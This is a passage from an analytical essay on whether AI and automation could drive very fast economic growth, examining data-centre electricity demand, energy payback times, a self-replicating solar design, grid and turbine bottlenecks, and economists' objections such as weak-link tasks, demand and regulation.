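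The early forecasters did not allow for gains in efficiency. Data-centre electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose by 56% in the next five years, and then hardly grew for most of the 2010s, although people used the internet far more. Operators ran several virtual servers on each physical one, and companies moved computing from inefficient server rooms to large, well-cooled sites.

Lovins also argues that proposed data centres are a poor guide to future demand. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, according to Spencer and Singh. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, and national forecasts extrapolated from such hotspots are bound to be too high.

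Lovins expected data centres to account for 5–10% of the growth in world electricity use to 2030. In 2025 they accounted for roughly 8%, within his range, adding about 70 terawatt-hours.

But this history is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the saving in the 2010s came from steps that operators can take only once. A site that cuts its overhead ratio from 2 to 1.2 saves 40% of its electricity, but reaching 1, the lowest possible value, would save only 17% of what remains. Some of the old forecasts were also wrong mainly about timing. Özgün and colleagues count a 2015 prediction that data-centre demand would triple within a decade as a false alarm. Compared with common estimates of around 200 terawatt-hours for the mid-2010s, demand had grown about 2.4-fold by 2025.

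### Cheaper computing, more computing

Efficiency can also raise demand, because it makes computing cheaper, so people buy more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If it is strong enough to raise total energy use, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in 1865.

Whether more efficient software raises total electricity use depends on the price elasticity of demand for AI tasks. If better software halves both the cost and the energy of a task, and the elasticity is 1.5, people run 2.8 times as many tasks and total electricity use rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they run 1.4 times as many tasks and electricity use falls by 29%.

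The size of the rebound also depends on whether the saving comes from chips or software. An eight-chip server uses about $10,500 worth of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, which is 7.5% of its $140,000 annual rent. A chip that needed half the power but cost the same would lower the cost of computing by less than 4%, and few customers would respond. Software that needs half as many calculations saves the chip's time as well as its power, so it could produce a large rebound. Spencer and Singh cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months.

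The recent figures look like a rebound. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. That is consistent with a fifteenfold increase in the number of tasks of constant difficulty. Cheaper computing cannot explain all of the increase, because AI also became able to do things that were previously unavailable at any price.

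Most of the new work is not chat. Google estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion queries a day would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) points out that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read.

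AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more electricity than simple text replies. Spencer and Singh estimate that a medium-sized model's chips use 0.05 watt-hours for a simple text reply, while a moderate agent task with step-by-step reasoning uses about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. Ten billion such agent tasks a day would use about 180 terawatt-hours a year. The estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Kauf argues that the planned investment makes sense only if such uses grow very quickly.

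Agents also remove a limit on the demand for computing. People can read only so much text and watch only so much video, but agents can work for other agents at any hour. In an economy where machines design and build machines, demand would depend on how much work there was to do rather than on human attention.

Özgün and colleagues built both effects into a model of the industry that runs to 2060. Falling prices attract more users and more use, while rising energy costs push companies towards more efficient chips. Efficiency offsets only part of the growth in demand, and AI overtakes other computing in the 2030s. But electricity use doesn't grow uncontrollably, partly because grids and chip factories limit how many data centres companies can build.

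### Adding self-replication

These projections start from expected server shipments or market forecasts, and they assume that companies with human staff, not other machines, build the hardware. The closest the IEA comes to modeling self-replication is an estimate that world energy demand in 2035 would be only 1–4% higher if AI sped up economic growth. In that analysis, most of the extra growth comes from knowledge-based services in rich countries, which use little energy.

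Full automation of industry would raise projected electricity demand much further, mostly outside data centres. In Binder's transition model, American utilities double their output in roughly four to five years. At the current growth rate of about 2% a year, American electricity demand would rise by about a tenth in that time.

If electricity grew in line with utilities as a whole, less than a tenth of the new supply would run the machines that replace people. The model's 20 million robots would use 175 terawatt-hours a year, and servers to replace all 160 million American workers, at 130 workers per server, would use another 130 terawatt-hours. Doubling American electricity use would add about 4,000. The rest of the new supply would go mainly to the metal, machinery and construction that rapid growth requires.

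If the whole world followed the same path, it would add about 28,600 terawatt-hours. The IEA expects data centres to add 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, about one-sixtieth as much.

Data centres alone would take longer to reach that scale. Suppose full automation arrives in 2030, when AI-focused data centres use 465 terawatt-hours, and computing capacity then doubles every year while efficiency doubles every two years. These data centres would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours in 2035, about one and a half times the top of the IEA's range for all data centres. In 2040 they would use 14,900 terawatt-hours, half of what the world uses today. If chips stopped becoming more efficient in 2030, the data centres would reach 14,900 terawatt-hours in 2035.

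## Can electricity supply grow as fast as the machines?

A server without power does nothing, and adding more servers doesn't help. If every machine needs a fixed amount of electricity, the number of running machines can grow no faster than

growth of electricity supply + growth of efficiency

If electricity supply grows by 4% a year and the machines' energy efficiency by 3%, the number of machines can grow by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, even if factories could double it in one year.

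The number of machines can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while if they use electricity that now goes to other users. AI-focused data centres used only about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. If their use doubled every two years and the supply stayed constant, they would use a quarter of it after eleven years and all of it four years later. In Ely and Szentes's model, where the electricity supply never grows, the number of machines has to level off.

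### When other inputs can replace a scarce resource

Growth can continue with a fixed resource if other inputs can partly stand in for it. Trammell and Korinek model this with the formula

Y = A × M^α × W^(1−α)

M combines machines and workers, W is a natural resource in fixed supply, and A is now the general level of technology. The resource receives a share 1 − α of all income. In the long run machines grow at the same rate as output, because people invest a constant share of output in them. If workers no longer limit production, output therefore grows at g = g_A + αg, where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Solving for g gives

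g = g_A/(1 − α)

With a resource share of 5%, the economy grows 20 times as fast as technology does. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more machines. Those machines raise output by another 0.95%, which pays for more machines, and so on, and the increases add up to 20%. Without automation, the multiplier is only 1.5, because machines are the only input that accumulates and they receive about a third of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy would therefore grow by 1.5% a year before automation and 20% a year after it.

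Without technological progress, growth would slow very gradually and eventually stop. Each doubling of the number of machines lowers output per machine by only 3.4%, so after ten doublings each machine still produces 71% of what it did originally. In the earlier example where the machine stock grew by 15% a year, growth would have slowed to about 8% a year by then. It would stop only when the stock was about 90 million times its original size.

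The resource share of income stays at 5% in this model because Trammell and Korinek assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. With a lower elasticity, that share would rise towards 100% and growth would stop much sooner. They put the present share of natural resources below 5% and see no clear upward trend, so they doubt that a hard limit is close.

How far other inputs can substitute for electricity depends on the period. Over a few months, machines need electricity in nearly fixed proportions, because owners can't redesign a server or smelter they have already built. Over ten years, they can replace both with more efficient ones. But the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so substitution can't continue forever. Unlike W, electricity is something an economy can make more of. The fixed resources are sunlight and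 land, which are still plentiful. For the next several doublings, growth in supply depends on how quickly power plants can provide the energy to build more power plants.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar farm takes a year to do this, a group of these farms can't double in a month, even if panels, land and labour are free.

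Suppose a power system delivers P watts and grows at a rate g, so it adds gP watts of capacity a year. If the payback time is T years, building that capacity takes energy at a rate of gPT, which can't exceed P. Therefore

g ≤ 1/T

If a power plant takes a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it, electricity supply can't grow faster than 100% a year. A society that uses only a tenth of its energy to build power plants can expand its supply by at most 10% a year, so doubling it takes about seven years.

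In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder extended this idea to every industry in the American input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make the amount of its own product needed to duplicate its capacity, including the amount its suppliers use. He assumed that robots do the work, factories run day and night, and firms have removed offices and other things that only human workers need.

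| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback in an all-electric solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's energy sources, energy production is the slowest part of the economy to reproduce itself, though machine tools are almost as slow. Electric power has a short payback time in the first column partly because builders get much of their energy from fuels instead of electricity. In the solar economy, every furnace and excavator runs on electricity from panels, and the panels take a lot of energy to make. Electric power's 572-day payback in that economy would limit growth to 0.64 a year even if everything else required no resources.

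The whole economy can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with today's energy sources, doubling in about seven months, and at 0.48 a year with solar, doubling in about 17 months. If energy cost nothing, the rate with today's sources would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would hold growth back. Better power plants would therefore speed up growth moderately with today's sources and much more with solar.

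### How long could fossil fuels last?

The faster growth rate depends on fuel that would soon run short. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels already used went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Duplicating them would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that people burn in the meantime. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than is left.

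The 500 billion figure is a rough estimate based on the share of the economy that goes into investment, and the calculation assumes today's methods. Chemical plants can turn coal or natural gas into liquid fuel, and electric vehicles don't need liquid fuel. Gas would last longer than oil because people have used only 16% of the recoverable total. Gas shortages would begin when the economy was eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for many doublings of the economy, but burning it would cause catastrophic warming.

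Binder also used US government cost projections to calculate how fast the economy could grow if a single technology supplied all its power. These calculations still include offices and other human needs, so the comparable growth rates are 0.79 per year with today's energy sources and 0.58 per year if oil and gas became five times as expensive to extract.

| Power source | 2023 technology | 2030 technology | 2035 technology |
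|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Storage reduces the solar economy's growth by about a third, and four hours of storage isn't enough to run a steel mill through the night. Binder agrees that a reliable supply would need more. The figures of 0.45 and 0.49 are therefore optimistic for factories that run day and night, unless wind, nuclear or hydroelectric plants fill the gaps. A mixed grid would probably do better than any single source, but the calculation doesn't include one.

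Replacing fossil fuels would also raise electricity demand by 42%, even though an electric motor does the same work as a fuel-burning engine with about a third of the energy.

### Solar power designed to reproduce

Glass and metal frames protect today's solar panels outdoors for 25 years. Like other long-lasting equipment, they make little sense in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder, with help from Anthropic's Claude, therefore designed a solar power system that lasts only one year and takes as little energy as possible to build.

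The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Most of the rest is plastic that keeps the layers dry and intact.

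A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts a quarter of that to electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. Making a square metre of the film alone takes about 4.1 million joules, which it generates in just over a day.

Delivering the power takes much more energy than making the film. For each watt that reaches a customer 1,000 kilometres away at any hour, the system needs the following:

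- The panels take 0.15 million joules, because the field must be larger to make up for losses.
- Cables, converters and pylons take 0.57 million.
- Storage takes 0.17 million. It uses batteries that turn iron into rust and back, and holds about half a day's power.

The total is 0.90 million joules, which one watt supplies in 10.4 days. Recovering the energy invested would take 4.3 days if the power were used next to the panels and 28 days if it were transmitted 3,000 kilometres. A fast-growing industry would therefore have a strong reason to move to the desert instead of bringing the desert's power to existing cities.

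### From a ten-day payback to a doubling time

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in 7.2 days if every part started working as soon as workers used energy on it. In practice, aluminium has to cool, and a new solar field can't produce power until sunrise. If workers use the energy an average of L days before the system first produces power, the earlier formula for construction delays gives a growth rate of g = e^(−gL)/T, where T is the payback time. A delay of 2.4 days would then raise the doubling time to 8.7 days.

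The factories take energy to build as well, and this counts for more when most of them are new. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average aluminium smelter is less than three weeks old. Binder's lightweight version would need 16 days of operation before the energy it had used to make aluminium equalled the energy that went into building it. Including 36 such processes changes the condition, before any delays, from g × 10.4 = 1 to

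g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

with g measured per day. The solution is 0.054, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to build the factories and wait for materials brings it to 16.

Binder repeated the calculation with and without storage, and with and without the long power line. The doubling time ranged from nine to 23 days. When he added as much as 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, it was still between about ten days and a month. When he replaced his lightweight factories with the amounts of equipment in today's input-output tables, it was 32 days. That check matters because Claude had estimated the weight of each factory, and the trucks in the design needed only about a nineteenth as much equipment as today's trucking industry.

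Several parts of the system remain untested. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but no one makes them on a large scale, and a thin plastic version would have to survive a year of sun and rain. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Known reserves of caesium, which goes into the perovskite, would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's present energy use. A different recipe might avoid caesium, but nobody has shown it would work as well. The system also needs more than half a day of storage to get through a cloudy week.

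A terawatt of the film covers 25,000 square kilometres, before losses in storage and transmission. To double that in 16 days, robots would have to install film over an area the size of Greater London every day. If growth then stopped, rebuilding the whole system every year, including the cables and batteries, would take only about 3% of its energy. But a system large enough for the whole world would produce at least 45 million tons of waste plastic film containing lead each year.

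The estimate is most useful as an answer to the claim that energy makes fast growth physically impossible. It is much weaker evidence that the economy could double in weeks. Binder thinks that chips, robots and vehicles might limit growth more than energy would, since they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

### New power plants in the United States and China

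American companies planned to add 86 gigawatts of generating and storage capacity in 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), a report from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. That would be a record, up from 53 gigawatts in 2025. Solar makes up 51% of the planned capacity, batteries 28% and wind 14%.

These figures overstate the new supply of electricity, because batteries don't generate any and solar farms produce little or nothing for much of the day. If the solar farms average 25% of full power, the wind farms 35% and the other plants 60%, they would generate about 165 terawatt-hours a year, or about 4% of American consumption, before subtracting the output of old plants that close. That would comfortably cover current demand growth of close to 2% a year. But in Binder's transition model, American utilities double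 their output in four to five years, which would take more than five times as much new supply each year.

China builds far more generating capacity. It added 543 gigawatts in 2025, including 311 of solar and 119 of wind, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that the country's electricity consumption rose by 5% to 10,368 terawatt-hours. That increase, about 490 terawatt-hours, was as much as all the world's data centres used that year. An AI industry limited by electricity would therefore find it easier to grow in China, if it could get the chips.

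For a while, Chinese solar capacity grew almost as fast as Binder's automated economy, with people doing much of the work. It rose by 43.8% in the year to October 2025, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025), fast enough to double in less than two years. Growth then slowed to 16.3% in the year to October 2026, when capacity reached 1,330 gigawatts, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) puts capacity at 1,200 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so China added about 130 gigawatts in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 253 in the same months of 2025. It added about 70 gigawatts of wind in both periods.

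The slowdown seems more likely to have happened because the grid and its customers couldn't use the additional power profitably than because there were too few factories, which had supplied twice as many panels a year earlier. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese power plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Total capacity grew by 10.9%, but the 8% drop in hours offset most of that growth. Larger producers generated just 1.8% more electricity, although that figure leaves out most rooftop solar.

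China can meet its official wind and solar goal for 2030 without returning to the earlier pace. The goal is 2,800 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?*. Global Times' *China's wind and solar power capacity tops 2 billion kW* (2026) reports that the total had already passed 2,000 gigawatts in September 2026. To reach the goal, China would need to add about 180 gigawatts a year, less than half of what it added in 2025. These targets are poor forecasts, though, since China reached its previous one six years early.

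### Waiting for turbines, transformers and connections

Gas plants can run at any hour, which makes them attractive for data centres, but buyers wait years for the turbines. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its German competitor Siemens Energy had nearly 70 gigawatts on order and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

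Together, those turbines could generate about 980 terawatt-hours a year if they ran 60% of the time. That is twice the increase in data-centre demand that the IEA expects by 2030, but only a quarter of American consumption, and customers all over the world have ordered the turbines.

A five-year wait for a turbine comes from the backlog of orders, not the time it takes to make one. If GE Vernova needs five years to deliver 116 gigawatts, it makes about 23 gigawatts a year, and doubling production would halve the wait. Manufacturers are expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the American market, according to Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. But a new factory pays off only if demand lasts. Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, reports that Siemens Energy's executives think demand could stay high through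 2035 and mention customers in many industries besides data centres. Still, the rush seems to be easing. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes the company's recent orders as strong but slower.

Electricity also has to reach its users. Transformers change its voltage between the power plant, the long-distance lines and the customer, so nearly every new plant and data centre needs them. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer production capacity by 50% by 2030. That is roughly 10% a year, a rate at which capacity doubles in about seven years. This would be fast for an old industry, but far too slow for an economy that doubles every year or two.

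A data centre can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own power, which is tempting in places like Texas, where many large users are waiting to connect. But it may then have to wait for turbines, and it needs spare generators because it can't draw on the grid when one breaks down. Solar panels and batteries are easier to get, but they take up a lot of land. At 40 watts per square metre, a one-gigawatt site would need 25 square kilometres of panels, and more to cover losses and winter.

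Automation could shorten some of these delays. Robots could build turbine factories, wind transformer coils and string power lines, and AI could do the studies that grid operators require before they connect a new customer. Robots seem less likely to speed up disputes over where power lines should go.

### Higher prices

Data centres have so far had their clearest effect on the price of equipment. The price of gas turbines has risen by 50%, according to Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*. The effect on the price of electricity is much smaller. If the turbine is a third of a plant's cost, and paying for the plant is a third of the cost of its electricity, the electricity becomes 5 or 6% more expensive. The effect of data centres on household bills is harder to measure, because bills also cover fuel, storm repairs and the replacement of old power lines.

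If electricity became scarce, data centres could outbid most other users. Electricity makes up about 7.5% of a server's rent, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing by only about 7.5%. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.40 at ten cents each and $2.80 at twenty. Aluminium has usually sold for two to three dollars a kilogram, so many smelters would have to close or raise their prices.

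Taking power from heavy industry would let AI services keep growing during an electricity shortage, but it could slow self-replication. An economy that builds its own machines needs aluminium as well as computing. The price of aluminium would rise until smelters could afford electricity again, making robots, cables and solar panels more expensive. An economy made up mostly of heavy industry couldn't avoid a shortage by diverting power from that industry to data centres.

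### Land, sunlight and heat

People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. That leaves room for energy use to double about twelve times, but most of the light falls on the sea, and panels convert only part of the rest. If panels produced 40 watts per square metre, supplying the world's present 18 terawatts would take about 450,000 square kilometres before losses, an area the size of Sweden. Covering all land with panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times present use.

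That is a little over eight doublings, which would take 12 years for an economy growing at 0.48 a year and about four and a half months for a power system that doubled every 16 days. Conflicts over land would begin long before then, because farms, forests and cities occupy much of it. The minimal solar design could therefore grow at its top speed for only a few months.

Heat sets another limit, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that this will restrict AI's growth within decades. They consider solar and wind power safe because these redirect heat that the Earth already receives, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear reactors add new heat. They also warn of sudden ecological collapse at some limit, which they don't estimate.

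A rough calculation suggests that the heat released by energy use is negligible now but would become significant if energy use grew fast enough. Current use of 18 terawatts, spread over the whole planet, is 0.035 watts per square metre, while the warming effect of greenhouse gases and other human pollution is about 3 watts per square metre. Energy use would have to rise about 85-fold to match that. An economy that ran on nuclear power and grew at 0.5 a year would get there in about nine years. With coal, the carbon dioxide would cause severe warming much sooner.

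Solar power can heat the planet more than Zhu and Zhu suggest, because dark panels absorb light that pale ground would have reflected. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did, while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Solar power would then heat the planet slightly more than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity, not counting the reactor's waste heat. Panels that replaced darker ground, or reflected the wavelengths they can't use, would add less heat.

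Zhu and Zhu also discuss moving data centres into orbit so that their heat never reaches the Earth. But space has no air or water to carry heat away, so equipment there can lose heat only by radiating it. A data centre drawing several gigawatts would need several square kilometres of radiators, and rockets would have to carry them into orbit.

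## What could keep growth slow even if machines can build machines?

Shortages of chips, electricity and metals can delay an industrial expansion, but machines could eventually build more chip factories, power plants and mines. Other obstacles could slow growth even with plenty of hardware. Some work may always need people, the output may have no buyers, governments may forbid the expansion, or AI labour may be expensive or unreliable.

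Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether each of nine objections is enough by itself to rule out explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work. They define explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds back AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
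| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely |
| People can't trust AI to do what they want | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research gets too hard | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics set a limit | Very unlikely |

Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to hold, the chance that at least one does could be large. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance and "very unlikely" means 3%, that chance would be 48% if the objections were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections aren't independent, because several depend on how easily one kind of work can replace another, so the combined risk should be lower. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work,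 and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

Two of the nine hardly matter for Binder's growth rate, which assumes no research and counts physical output rather than GDP.

### Work that only people can do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) modelled AI as the latest stage in the long-running automation of tasks. The tasks in their model are gross complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output. An economy can therefore automate nearly everything and still grow slowly, although explosive growth is possible if AI takes over all of production and research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

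Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much the weak links matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value for σ is 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in half of all paid human work, or about a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth.

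This helps explain why computers didn't speed up growth. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year even as computing became vastly cheaper, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth since then, even with the same improvements in machines.

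Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI that can do nearly all work would let investment increase the supply of labour, which earlier technologies never did. The history of computing is therefore good evidence only about AI that does some of the work, not all of it.

### Can freed workers raise the ceiling?

If people still do 5% of the work and machines do unlimited amounts of the other 95%, the formula limits output to 20^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. With σ at 0.3, that limit is only 3.6 times.

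Binder replies that this leaves out the workers whom machines replace. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. Moving them multiplies the formula's ceiling by 20, to 20^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Ceiling if workers don't move | Ceiling if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
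| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 1,090 | 21,700 |

Binder's twentyfold expansion is thus the most cautious case, in which tasks can't replace one another at all. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every worker freed by automation can do the remaining work. If that work is surgery or repairing chip-making equipment, former drivers and bookkeepers would need years of training, and the lower ceilings would apply in the meantime.

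The ceiling also depends on whether "one task in 20" means 5% of all tasks or 5% of the tasks people do now. Binder's figure of 72 times today's output holds only if it means the tasks people do now. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81% of tasks in American business, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT to classify lists of tasks. If 5% of all tasks stayed human, people would go from doing 19% of tasks to doing 5%, and the labour available for each would rise only 3.8-fold. With σ at 0.3 and labour's present 58% share of income, the ceiling would then be about 8.5 times today's output.

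The limited amount of input that machines can supply also constrains growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds nine times the present input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if every task is automated.

An economy growing at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year would reach a twentyfold ceiling in about five years. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but this is a forecast about technology that the input-output tables can't support.

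The last tasks are the most valuable to automate, so there would at least be a strong incentive to try. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of the work each year, with σ at 0.5 and workers moving freely. Reducing the human share of work from 100% to 50% takes 50 years and raises the ceiling fourfold, while reducing it from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling by the same factor in only five years. Slow growth during most of the process is therefore weak evidence of how it ends.

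### Cost disease

When machines make some things cheap, the things they can't make take up a larger share of people's spending. Economists call this cost disease, after William Baumol's work on services such as live music. Suppose people initially spend equally on manufactured goods and personal care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. If factories then make a hundred times as many goods and the amount of care stays the same, total output doesn't quite double, and care takes 99% of spending.

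The factories still make a hundred times as many goods, though. As with automated capital goods, weak links slow self-replication only if they are in the industries that build machines. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may keep for decades: comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last two seem likely to delay a new factory, and its designers could choose wiring that robots can install.

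Some weak links exist because people prefer humans to do the work. Chess fans still pay to watch people play, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5–10% of today's tasks. Even if the share were 25%, with σ at one-third, output could rise eightfold. Such preferences could hold down GDP for a long time, but people don't care whether humans make their steel. If robots couldn't learn even one essential job in mining, machine building or chip making, that would hinder self-replication much more than keeping many childcare jobs for humans.

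### Who would buy all this?

Most of what a fast-growing machine economy produces is bought by businesses within it, so growth can continue without more consumer demand as long as the owners want more capacity. Consumer demand would limit the growth of goods like cars. If car production doubled every year, households would soon have more cars than they could drive, and people who had lost their wages couldn't buy any.

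Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting custom-built mansions or round-the-clock personal care. In Binder's calculation, the economy doubles every 20 months when half of output goes into growth. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about five and a half years. Unmet needs could therefore justify the first several doublings, provided the people with those needs also have an income.

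After that, growth would depend on wants with no obvious limit. Rivalry might keep owners reinvesting, as Binder expects, and an arms race could use any amount of steel. But owners who felt safe and comfortable might choose to consume more or stop expanding. So the demand objection is a better argument that growth would eventually slow than that it would start slowly.

Investment can also collapse long before people have everything they want, because investors pay now for sales they expect later. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports on a survey dated 30 November 2026, in which macroeconomists expected growth to continue and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026, and Econbrowser asks whether financial markets will keep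 supporting that. A crash could delay the expansion by several years, though the data centres and factories would remain.

### Slow adoption

AI has barely changed most businesses so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms use AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity is still small.

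Against this, one researcher in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* argues that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared. The two views are compatible, since a firm can buy a tool in a day and take years to reorganise around it. Binder adds that capable AI would arrive more like a wave of skilled workers than a new kind of machine. New firms could also build automated factories without waiting for existing firms to change, although they would start small.

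Slow adoption lowers annual growth by spreading the same gain over more years, but it is a strong objection to explosive growth only if some tasks stay with people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years wouldn't count as explosive, since it averages only about 12% a year. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, which would mean 26–36% a year. If some tasks stay with people and output can rise only twentyfold, however, a 12-year transition would keep average growth below 30%.

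### Laws and rivalry

Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, ban AI from certain jobs, or use intellectual property law to cut off training data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because the gains from breaking them would be enormous and better software keeps making AI cheaper to train. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

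Binder makes the same argument about states and countries. If one American state bans the robots, the factories move to a neighboring state, and if the United States bans them while China doesn't, China soon has far more industry.

However, a self-replicating industry is harder to hide than a blueprint because it needs land, mines, power lines and chip factories. The most advanced chip factories also need machines from a single company. Governments can act quickly, too. Binder mentions that days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the United States temporarily put export controls on it.

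Rivalry between countries would also take years to undermine a limit on AI. If the large economies agreed to a limit and a country with 1% of the world's industry ignored it, that country would have to double its output every year for almost seven years to match the rest. The others would see this happening and could impose sanctions or lift their own limits. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI limits to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect but does exist. Competition makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but it is less of an obstacle to a pause of several years among the few countries that could expand fastest.

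### Expensive or unreliable AI

Replacing workers with AI makes growth faster only if the AI is cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for output to grow by more than 30% a year without any improvement in technology:

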